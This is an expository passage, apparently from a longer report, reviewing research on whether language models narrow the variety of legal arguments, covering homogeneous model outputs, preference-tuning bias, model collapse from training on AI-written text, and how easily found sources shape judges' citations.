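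The older debates could have been in the models' training data, but memorisation doesn't seem to be the cause of their lower unique rate. In six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some of them too recent to be in three of the models' training data, the unique rate was 84.0% for humans and 35.6% for the models.

### Asking for something different

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays at once, with arguments as varied as possible. Unique rates rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which is higher than the human rate. The models can evidently produce many more arguments than they do by default.

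A typical model found only about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together found 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The models also raised many points that no human writer had, although about five writers per debate is a small sample of what people might say.

This is fairly encouraging for the tenant's lawyer. The essential-service theory is the kind of argument that one person in a group might make, and five models prompted for variety found about two-thirds of such arguments. A lawyer who asks one model one question is much less likely to find it.

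Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, also found that models can produce more varied answers than they first give. When they asked for a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, the models kept returning Euclid's, though mathematicians know at least 200. When they asked ten times for a piece about a well-known member of some profession, they got between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average, depending on the model. Every model they tested gave more names when they asked for several at once or requested alternatives in follow-up messages. An experienced lawyer may routinely ask for alternatives, but a tenant with no lawyer has less reason to, because the first answer looks complete.

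### Whether switching models helps

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) offer evidence against the suggestion, drawn from Raghavan's word games, that a lawyer who wants an unexpected argument should try another model. They put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers from each. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where identical answers score 1.

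The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers shared phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases.

Two answers to the same question will score fairly high on similarity even if they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for such pairs. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, a threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared subject and format don't explain the whole effect. But that study collected no human answers, so we can't tell from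 its data whether people would have varied more.

The two teams also disagree about the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues found two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant image, the river, which appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many rare ones. Using the same entropy formula that gives N for legal arguments, they calculated an effective number of 6.2 images. Much of that variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86.

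Schaeffer and colleagues are right that "two clusters" is a poor description and that this matters. If rare images already appear by default, better prompts can bring out more of them, as their tests confirmed. But their count also shows that users who ask for a single answer see little variety, and most people drafting a complaint will ask for only one.

Model output has become more varied over time by at least one measure. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 systems about 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million factual claims, and applied the same formula to them. Variety rose in most model families between late 2022 and 2025, but every system still produced a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results on the same topic. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, while retrieval generally increased variety. The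 effect of retrieval matters for law, where research tools usually rely on it, although the study measured factual claims about a topic, not arguments for one side of a case.

### What counts as reasonable

Evidence from legal questions is thinner. The law often requires people to act reasonably instead of setting a fixed number. For instance, a landlord may have to give a tenant reasonable notice before entering the flat. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, surveyed 500 people on 25 questions about such standards. About half gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Twenty-six models answered the "reasonable" version of each question 20 times.

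The models' typical answers were mostly close to the human ones, but the spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered more tightly. At least half of all the models' answers on the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50, and nearly all their answers on a landlord's notice were 24 hours. Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

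Some of this agreement may come from legal knowledge. California's statute, for example, presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice. The survey participants were members of the public with no particular reason to know that, and a panel of landlord-tenant lawyers might also have clustered on 24 hours.

The models' answers sometimes varied more than people's. When asked how long the government may reasonably detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and the models gave 90. The typical distance from the median was 8 days for people and 60 for models.

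The models' answers to that question also tended to favour governments and companies, and a shared bias can matter more than a narrow range of answers. Their median limit on how long an employer can stop a former employee from joining a competitor was 12 months, compared with 6 for people. If employees who represent themselves take such figures from a model, they may ask for less than a jury would have given them.

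Two people can both answer "24 hours" for different reasons, so a survey that collects only numbers can't measure how varied their arguments are. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) came closer by studying reasons. In its simulation, AI agents faced four AI regulation problems, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, defended it and voted. Some groups had ten agents, each running a different open model, and others had five copies of one model. Hota and Jokinen used language models to sort the reasons into ten themes and checked a tenth of the labels by hand.

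The mixed groups drew on a wider range of themes than the groups whose agents all ran the same model. Fairness accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the mixed groups' reasons, but often for more than 70% of proposals in the same-model groups. In the collision case, preventing harm supplied 30% to 40% of the mixed groups' reasoning, while in the same-model groups it rarely passed 15% on any of the four problems. Appeals to consent or the common good almost disappeared in the same-model groups.

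The same ten models took part in both arrangements, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference. Perhaps the agents brought in other reasons when they had to respond to proposals unlike their own. If so, opposing lawyers who use different models might produce a more varied exchange than lawyers who share one. But the mixed groups were also twice as large, and Hota and Jokinen report the same-model results without statistical tests. They had no human groups for comparison. A theme is also much broader than an argument, since the theme of "fairness" could cover arguments about both quiet enjoyment and essential services.

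### Following rules and precedents

An AI judge that applied the law more rigidly than human judges do would leave less room for unusual arguments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o is more rigid by giving it an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Participants decided an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant, a difference they considered legally irrelevant.

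When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction of a remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time. Across the whole experiment, GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy swayed the judges. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so the judges could lawfully depart from it.

Posner and Saran's later study, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary case. A passenger hurt in a car accident was owed $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar harms. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied. Participants who sat in Wyoming had a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Those in South Dakota had a looser standard that favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The original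 experimenters took this to mean the state where driver and passenger both lived.

GPT-5 reached the expected result in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. The judges seem to have disliked the cap, since they applied it in 31% of their cases although the law required it in 46%.

Some of those departures were arguments rather than mistakes. Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard allows only one answer. One judge who chose Kansas law reasoned that the two friends shared a home state partly by chance, because of the driver's imprisonment, and that the rental car and the passenger's medical treatment were both in Kansas. GPT-5 never reached that conclusion under the standard. If every judge in South Dakota had adopted its draft, nobody would have put this reading of the standard on record.

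GPT-4.1, an older model, was consistent but scored only 50%. It applied the law of the parties' home state every time, which was right in the South Dakota cases and wrong in the Wyoming cases. If some judges had relied on GPT-4.1 and others on GPT-5, the two groups would have disagreed in every Wyoming case. Gemini 3 Pro, however, matched GPT-5 in every condition. When questions have an expected answer, the best models may therefore agree simply because they are all correct.

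Posner and Saran point out that running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times than polling 200 judges. The uniformity of the model's answers would matter if many judges consulted it. Even then, the experiments measure decisions, so they bear only indirectly on the variety of arguments. For example, a lawyer has little reason to argue for Kansas law in a South Dakota court if the judge's software always rejects that argument.

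### Why models prefer the usual answer

Models could give similar arguments because they learned from similar text. Patel and colleagues note that many developers draw on the same large collections of web pages. Jiang and colleagues add that one model's output may have entered another's training data. Jiang's team can't test either explanation because developers keep the details private.

Preference tuning narrows the range further. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes one explanation, typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025. People like what sounds familiar, so human raters tend to favour answers that the untuned model already considered likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. More ratings don't solve the problem, because a system that learns the raters' preferences perfectly will also learn this bias.

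A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose five arguments are equally good, but raters add a bonus to each in proportion to the logarithm of its original probability p. Under the usual mathematics of preference tuning, the new probability is then proportional to

p^γ

where γ is greater than 1 and grows with the strength of the bias. Take the familiar split in which quiet enjoyment has 80% and the other four arguments have 5% each. With γ = 2, quiet enjoyment rises to 98.5% and each of the others falls to about 0.4%. The effective number of arguments drops from 2.2 to 1.1, though no rater thought the other four were worse.

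Kim and colleagues found a matching preference in the software that developers use to score answers. They ran six automatic evaluators, including two trained on human ratings, on essays with common and unique main arguments. All six favoured the common ones. Among human-written essays, they favoured the common argument in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the evaluator, and all but the lowest figure were statistically significant. The common arguments may have been better on average, since several writers had chosen them independently. Either way, a developer who trains a model to score well on these evaluators will push it toward arguments that many people already make.

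Tuned models can also struggle to vary their answers on request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models were asked to choose evenly among several options, but more than 94% of calls returned the same one. On some prompts, the odds in favour of the most likely option exceeded a million to one. Users can make a model's choices more random by raising a setting called temperature, but doubling it from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

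The same models could describe the even split correctly. Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses this ability, called verbalized sampling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. A lawyer could ask for five grounds for suing over a disabled lock, with an estimate of how often lawyers use each, and consider the least common first.

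AI models do not inevitably produce less varied work than humans. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, depending on the model and dataset, output can be more varied than the human data it should match, and that further training on examples can correct both too little and too much variety.

### When people write with AI

Most lawyers who use AI don't file its first draft unchanged, so it may be more relevant to compare people who write alone with people who write with AI help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2024 Doshi and Hauser found that readers rated stories as more creative when the writers got ideas from AI, but that the stories were more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found that people's ideas were also more alike when they brainstormed with ChatGPT. The toy-design experiment that Youngblood and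 colleagues describe fits the same pattern.

Newer findings are mostly similar. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with and without AI, and 351 evaluators rated them without knowing which ones involved AI. Getting ideas from AI improved the weakest metaphors but not the best ones. In almost every group that used AI, higher ratings came with a less varied set of metaphors.

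The exception was a group of people writing in a second language who used AI to refine their work in their native language. Their ratings rose without a loss of variety. When nobody used AI, second-language writers had contributed the most variety, and their metaphors were as good as anyone else's. This could matter in court, since many self-represented litigants are not native English speakers and might describe a dispute in ways that a lawyer would not. That difference might survive if they use a model to help express their own ideas, but it could disappear if the model supplies the ideas.

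Variety also depends on how much of the work people hand over to AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares several ways of dividing the work as more of a population adopts AI. Average quality rose with adoption and variety fell, most steeply when users copied the AI's output. Variety fell less when the person and the AI both contributed, but it was still lower than without AI.

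These tasks reward originality for its own sake, and writers of metaphors don't have to persuade a judge or cite authority. A lawyer has professional reasons to reject a suggestion that doesn't fit the client's facts, but also to accept an argument that has won before. The experiments therefore make it plausible that briefs would become less varied, but they don't show by how much.

### The missing comparison of briefs

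None of these studies compares real briefs on the same legal question from before and after lawyers had AI. A researcher could adapt Kim and colleagues' method to do so by collecting tenants' briefs about lockouts from 2019 and 2026, extracting the arguments, and calculating the unique rate and the effective number of arguments for each year.

Changes in the law would be the main complication. If an appeals court had rejected the essential-service theory in 2023, lawyers would have dropped it with or without AI. The comparison would work best on a question that no higher court settled and no legislature acted on between the two years. It would also need similar mixes of lawyers and self-represented litigants in both years, because AI may have changed who files as well as what they argue.

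## Whether training on AI-written text narrows later models

If briefs become less varied, new models trained on them could offer fewer arguments than their predecessors. Nobody appears to have tested this with legal arguments. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train a model, have it generate text or images, train a new model on the output, and repeat.

### What happens when models learn from their own output

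Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known of these experiments in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model one 64-token passage at a time and had it write the next 64 tokens. They then used these continuations, a dataset as large as the original, to train the next model in the series.

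Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well than the first one. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original passages in each round of training. Without any original text, the output eventually became absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, but a model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

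Shumailov and colleagues call this process model collapse and divide it into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The early stage is the greater worry for legal argument because lawyers would stop using a model that gave them nonsense, but they might never notice that the essential-service argument had disappeared from its answers.

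Three kinds of error build up over the generations. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite sample rarely matches the mix it came from. A model may also be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to figures that form two clusters. The training procedure also introduces biases that would remain even with unlimited data and a large enough model.

The way the experiment generated text probably also influenced the result. The models used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so each new dataset leaned toward typical text from the start. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* reports a similar test that sampled text at random instead, and those models deteriorated too. After ten generations, perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, had risen from 47 to 102, and the training text retained only 59% of its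 original rare words.

### Why rare arguments go first

*RAG Collapse* explains sampling error with a die. Suppose you roll it ten times and never get a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it will never show a 2 again, though more rounds of rolling and reweighting can still change the odds of the other numbers.

The same thing can happen to an argument. Suppose a model learns about disabled locks from 200 briefs that an earlier model wrote. An argument that the earlier model used 20% of the time is practically certain to appear in them, but one that it used 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance of being missing. Unusual ideas dropped out of Peterson's simulation in the same way.

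Shumailov and colleagues show that if sampling is the only source of error and the process runs long enough, only one item will remain. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so an argument that starts at 20% would be the only one left in a fifth of runs. Sampling error reduces variety in every run, but it doesn't raise a common argument's average share across runs.

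Collapse by chance is also slow. In *Position*, a critique of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the expected time to total collapse grows with the number of training samples multiplied by the entropy of the original mix. For a dataset the size of the public internet, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing that collapse had begun.

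A narrow legal question has far fewer texts, so collapse would come sooner. With 200 briefs split 80/20 between two arguments, a standard formula from population genetics gives about 200 generations before one disappears, or two centuries at one new model a year. Chance loss therefore threatens arguments that are already rare much more than an argument that a fifth of lawyers make.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

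In the main version of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Developers have no reason to throw away their archives like this. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacement with accumulation, in which each generation's output is added to everything that came before.

They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of very simple children's stories called TinyStories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the earlier data, the models' error on stories they hadn't seen rose from one generation to the next, but when the new stories were added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell.

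Accumulation also gives later models more training text, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore ran another series in which the datasets grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so keeping the earlier text made a difference. The experiment shows that accumulation preserves what was in the first corpus, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those original stories, so they may not have been varied.

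Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear regression, a simple method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If E is the error after the first generation, the expected error after n generations is

replacement: E × n

accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its first value under replacement, but less than 1.64 times that value under accumulation. The error grows so little under accumulation because the nth dataset makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, and squaring the error shrinks the effect of its noise to 1/n².

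Results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers trained a series of models on 200,000 photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The later models still generated faces that differed in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses and accessories. A legal model that declined like this would still produce the leading arguments but not the unusual ones.

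### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Several concern average error, while others concern the loss of rare content or a fall in variety. In one study they discuss, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

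A model's average score can improve while rare content disappears. Suppose one question in a thousand calls for an unusual legal argument. If a new model fails on all of those questions but answers an extra 1% of the others correctly, its overall score rises by almost a full percentage point. Ott's mathematics thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), describes early collapse as rare patterns fading while average performance appears stable.

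Other researchers therefore measure rare content separately. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) separates the quality of a model's output from how much of the original range it covers, then forecasts the chance that coverage of a rare category will fall below a set level. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in training data, cites theoretical work in which collapse removes the rarest content rather than slightly reducing all content. It also cites work on language models that stayed fluent while becoming less factually accurate.

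According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that training on AI-written text made later output less varied in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning. Their measurement of meaning comes closest to measuring argumentative diversity, but two briefs about different locks can differ in meaning and still make the same argument.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect average performance to hold up as AI text accumulates alongside human text. They also expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how fast.

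### Chance loss and steady bias

A made-up example shows why the guarantee for accumulation may not protect a minority argument. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.

Suppose 80% of briefs about a disabled lock argue quiet enjoyment and the other 20% argue essential services. Each generation, a model learns the current shares and writes N = 200 new briefs, picking the argument for each at random in those proportions. We can measure diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen briefs make different arguments, which starts at 32%.

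Under replacement, each generation multiplies the expected diversity by

1 − 1/N

With 200 briefs, that is a loss of 0.5% each time. After 100 generations, about 61% of the original diversity remains.

Under accumulation, the new briefs join a growing pool, and the proportion of diversity lost at step t is

1 / (N(t + 1)²)

The first step removes 0.125% of the diversity and the second about 0.056%. The losses shrink so quickly that over 99% of the diversity survives, however many generations follow. Kazdan and colleagues proved that a bell curve likewise keeps nearly all its spread when a researcher repeatedly refits it to all the accumulated data, as Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. By their formula, adding 200 points per generation preserves about 99% of the variance.

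Now suppose each model also favours the more common argument, by raising both shares to the power 1.5 and rescaling them to add up to 100%. This is a milder version of the bias that preference tuning can cause. Leaving chance aside, the essential-services argument's share of briefs changes as follows.

| Generation | Replacement | Accumulation: whole pool | Accumulation: new briefs only |
|---|---|---|---|
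| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 12.8% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |

Accumulation only slows this decline, because a bias pushes the same way every time, while chance errors partly cancel out. The argument's share of the pool is 5.6% after ten generations and about 1% after a hundred.

The essential services argument would be even rarer in briefs a lawyer gets from the newest model than in the pool. By the tenth generation, only 1.6% of new briefs include it. The older briefs are still in the archive, so in this example the model's users would mostly stop seeing the argument long before it disappeared from the legal record.

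### What a steady supply of human work changes

Suppose 30% of each generation's new briefs come from lawyers who work without AI and still argue essential services 20% of the time. The argument's share then falls to about 7.6% and stays there rather than disappearing. With 10% human briefs it settles at 2.3%, and with 50% at 12.6%. Replacement and accumulation lead to the same level, but accumulation takes much longer.

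The same arithmetic suggests that training has had little effect on legal argument so far. Suppose a model that makes the minority argument 11.1% of the time wrote 4% of a corpus, about the share that Shah and Levy's detector flagged across all their complaints. If people wrote the rest and made the argument 20% of the time, its overall share would drop only to 19.6%. The effect would be far larger if AI drafted 70% of new filings, about the share that the Stanford researchers estimated for self-represented people in Santa Clara.

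*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* tested the effect of fresh human text on a series of very simple language models, using Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After 12 generations of training only on model output, the training text still contained 20% of the rare words it had started with. With 10% fresh text from the book in each generation, it contained 49%, and with 30% fresh text, 75%. Results for *Moby-Dick* were almost the same.

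The fresh text didn't have to supply all those words at once. At the 10% level, it contained only 15% of the rare words in any one generation. The models passed on some of the others, which had entered the series earlier. In the study's theory, the share of items that the series holds in the long run is

q = φ / (1 − (1 − φ)σ)

Here φ is the chance that fresh text contains an item, and σ is the chance that copying preserves an item from the previous generation. If φ is 0.15 and σ is 0.8, q is about 47%. If φ is zero and copying is imperfect, q is zero and every item eventually disappears.

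A model's earlier training can also preserve rare content. In the study's test with OPT-125m, the series of models kept 59% of its rare words, compared with the 33% expected from sampling error alone. Each generation started from the same pretrained model, which had probably learned many of those words elsewhere. Many legal models also begin as general models trained on decades of human writing, so they may have learned arguments missing from recent filings.

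Retaining old knowledge is a drawback when facts change, however. Another test in the study used 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed from one generation of models to the next. Models that built directly on their predecessor's training retained more when the facts stayed fixed, but gave more outdated answers when the facts changed. A legal model that retains a neglected argument may also retain cases that courts have since overruled.

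The study's main criticism is that earlier research treats human text as an archive that developers can draw on whenever they need it. The people who would write new text can now consult a model. In the lock-brief example, even a lawyer who wrote every word herself would count toward the model's 70% if she took her argument from a model.

### Several models instead of one

Lawyers don't all use the same model, and developers train on text from many models. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether this diversity helps. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own part and generated new text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the output, divided it among the copies again, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

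A single model did best at first because it trained on all the original text rather than a share of it, but its ability to predict real text declined sharply over later rounds. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four performed best, for both OPT-125m and GPT-2. With a larger model, performance in the single-model series declined more severely and the best group size rose to 16. Replacing 10% of the model-written text with original text in each round helped, especially when there was only one model, but hardly changed which group size was best.

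Hodel and West suggest two reasons. Models trained on different text can supply one another with missing information, and each model in a large group trains on less text per round, which helps once the text has become poor. The second reason has nothing to do with diversity, so the experiment may overstate how much diversity helps. The experiment also measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, not how varied their output was.

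The result may not apply to today's legal tools, because the models in the experiment each learned from different text, while commercial models probably share many sources. The commercial models that Kim and colleagues tested mostly gave the same main argument. A legal-aid group and a large landlord's law firm could make their models differ in a more useful way by training them on their own files, provided the output of both reached the public record.

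How AI text reaches a model also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. A model can learn entirely from AI-written data without collapsing if the model that wrote the data relied only on stable sources. It collapses if its data trace back to a model with no such source. By this reasoning, summaries of Harvard's old court decisions, like those NVIDIA used, are less risky to train on than briefs by models that learned from other models' briefs, because the decisions don't change.

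### When a filter does the narrowing

Developers usually train on only some of what a model writes, often generating more text than they need and keeping the best. Qiao and colleagues note that with a perfect way to recognise good text, this selection could prevent collapse and even produce better models than human data alone. They study organisations such as hospitals and banks, which can't share their records, so they must judge new data against a small, unrepresentative collection of their own.

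Qiao and colleagues prove that this kind of selection can narrow the data even when an organisation keeps all its old data. In their mathematical model, each round adds only the generated examples closest to a fixed target, and the variance of the data shrinks toward zero, quickly at first and then more slowly. The lock briefs followed a similar course when every model favoured quiet enjoyment.

They also ran tests with images. In one, the photographs covered ten categories, but the filter compared new images only with real photographs of aeroplanes, and the variety of the selected images fell rapidly. In another, ten organisations each held an unbalanced part of the real data. After ten rounds, the generated images scored 0.48 on a measure of how much of the real variety they covered when selection was random, and between 0.35 and 0.47 with three standard filters. The score was 0.57 or 0.58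 when the organisations built a shared reference without exchanging their raw data.

For photographs of faces, however, all three standard filters preserved more variety than random selection did, perhaps because even an unbalanced set of faces shows what most faces have in common.

Filtering generated text can also narrow it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* had the Darwin models generate extra text and kept the half that looked most probable compared with a separate sample of the book. After 12 generations, 2% of the rare words remained, compared with 20% when the study kept a random half. A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them, but the resulting models became worse at predicting human text. Rarity alone is therefore a poor test of quality, since an unusual word may be a mistake.

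A small legal specialty could lose uncommon arguments both by chance and through filtering. Suppose a tenants' organisation in one state wants its own model but has only 200 briefs about lockouts. It has a general model write several thousand more and keeps those that most resemble its own. With so few originals, uncommon arguments are more likely to be lost by chance. If the organisation's lawyers have nearly always argued quiet enjoyment, the filter will also tend to reject sound essential-service briefs, adding a steady bias toward the usual argument.

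This is an inference from research on other kinds of data. The organisation can check its filter more easily than a hospital could, because it can download opinions from every state, while a hospital can't download another hospital's patient records. Briefs would show what other tenants' lawyers have argued, but they are the hardest documents to get because most lockout cases begin in state courts.

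Model-generated labels can also do lasting damage when they are used to choose which variables to keep before fitting a model. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested this on a dataset with 4,088 gene measurements. When the system chose genes using labels that earlier models had generated, it discarded useful ones. Fitting the final model to real labels couldn't make up for the loss, because the model no longer had the information from those genes.

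Something similar could happen if a developer uses a model to select all filings about lockouts. The model might select the quiet-enjoyment briefs and miss one that mostly discusses heat, water and the meaning of "essential". If it does, the final model won't learn the essential-service argument from that collection, however carefully the developer trains it.

### Why better models leave the question open

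Developers now deliberately train models on AI-written text, partly because the supply of unused human text is shrinking, as Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to keep plenty of human text in the corpus, and cites evidence that models trained on text from a few AI sources are more fragile than those trained on text from many.

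Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers keep their older data, have become better at filtering, and train on ever larger corpora. Meta's first Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. These practices are very different from training each model only on the previous model's output.

Models have so far kept improving with AI-written text in their training data, contrary to the prediction that such text would make later models useless. NVIDIA's test model did better on legal tasks after training on data that included AI-written summaries, and by 2026 AI systems were settling open problems in mathematics.

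But these successes don't show whether models still offer as many different arguments. Most tests have an expected answer, and a filter that keeps correct answers will raise the score even if it keeps only one way of reaching them. Discarding false proofs does little harm in mathematics. On an open legal question, though, two incompatible arguments can both be sound, and a filter that keeps only the higher-rated one will discard the other. The automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favoured common arguments. A developer who used them to select training text would add the kind of steady bias that accumulation can't remove.

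Xie and Hu expect poorly monitored training on AI text to make models better on common cases but worse on rare ones. There is no clear sign yet that such training has made leading models less varied overall. Wright and colleagues found that the factual claims made by most model families became more varied while AI-written text was spreading online, though better training methods could have hidden some narrowing.

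A researcher could test for narrowing directly by training one model on briefs from before ChatGPT and another on the same briefs plus a large number of AI-written ones. The researcher would then ask both models many times for grounds to sue over a disabled lock, and check whether the second model's answers contain a smaller effective number of arguments.

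## Whether lawyers and judges follow what the reference base offers

As a reference, AI-written material affects later work only if lawyers and judges find it and rely on it. Measuring how closely they follow what they find is hard because the easiest cases to find are often important ones that judges would have cited anyway. An experiment in Ireland avoided this problem by making randomly chosen cases easier to find.

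### Wikipedia articles on Irish cases

Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, chose Ireland because Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on Irish cases when they began. They sorted 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions into 77 pairs, matched by area of law, year and how often judges had cited them. Law students and staff at Maynooth University wrote an article on each decision. The researchers then randomly picked one decision from each pair, published its article on Wikipedia and held back the other article. Most of the chosen articles went online in May 2020, and the researchers counted citations through the end of that year.

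In the year before publication, judges cited each case about 0.52 times a month. Publishing an article added about 0.12 citations a month compared with cases without a published article, an increase of 23%. This overall result is only marginally significant, because a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time if the articles had no effect.

The increase came almost entirely from the High Court, which hears witnesses and is the first to decide major cases. Its citations rose by 66%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no detectable change. Thompson and colleagues suspect that workload explains the difference, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the two higher courts.

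The articles also seem to have affected how judges wrote. The team had written articles for both groups of cases, and judgments grew closer in vocabulary to the published articles than to the unpublished ones. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the articles' quotations from the cases. Some versions of this test were not statistically significant at the usual level, so the evidence on wording is weaker than the evidence on High Court citations.

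It isn't clear who was reading Wikipedia. The researchers had no access to the lawyers' filings, but they argue that judges or their staff were using it directly. Citations that supported the judge's conclusion rose, while citations to cases that the judge distinguished (explained as not applying) barely changed. If only lawyers had used Wikipedia, both kinds should have risen, because lawyers on both sides would have been using it. But the cases in the trial averaged 3.0 supporting citations each and only 0.42 distinguishing ones, so the same percentage increase in distinguishing citations would have been much harder to see.

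The trial is good evidence that what is easy to find affects what judges cite, even in a profession that discourages the use of Wikipedia. It doesn't show that the law became narrower, because judges may have cited the 77 published cases in addition to other precedents rather than instead of them. If someone wrote articles only about neglected cases, the same effect would probably make citations more varied.

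AI could weaken this effect or move it elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues note that vLex, a commercial legal database, had begun to summarise judgments with language models. Once every case has a summary, a summary no longer gives any case an advantage, and a case's place in the search results matters more.

### From brief to opinion

Lawyers also give judges material directly, in their briefs. Bennardo and Chew (2019), in *Citation Stickiness*, measured how much of it the judges used. They took 25 appeals from 2017 in each of the thirteen federal appeals courts and compared the cases cited in the briefs with those cited in the opinions. They call a citation "sticky" if it appears in a brief and then in the court's opinion.

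Of the 7,552 cases the courts cited, 49% had appeared in at least one brief. Most of the rest probably came from the courts' own research. In one opinion, 31 of the 33 cited cases did not appear in the briefs, while in another all 11 did.

In their opinions, the courts used only 16% of the 23,479 cases cited in the briefs. They used 38% of the cases that both sides cited. These figures imply a rate of about 11% for cases that only one side cited. Both sides tend to cite a case when it is plainly relevant, so their agreement may not itself persuade the court.

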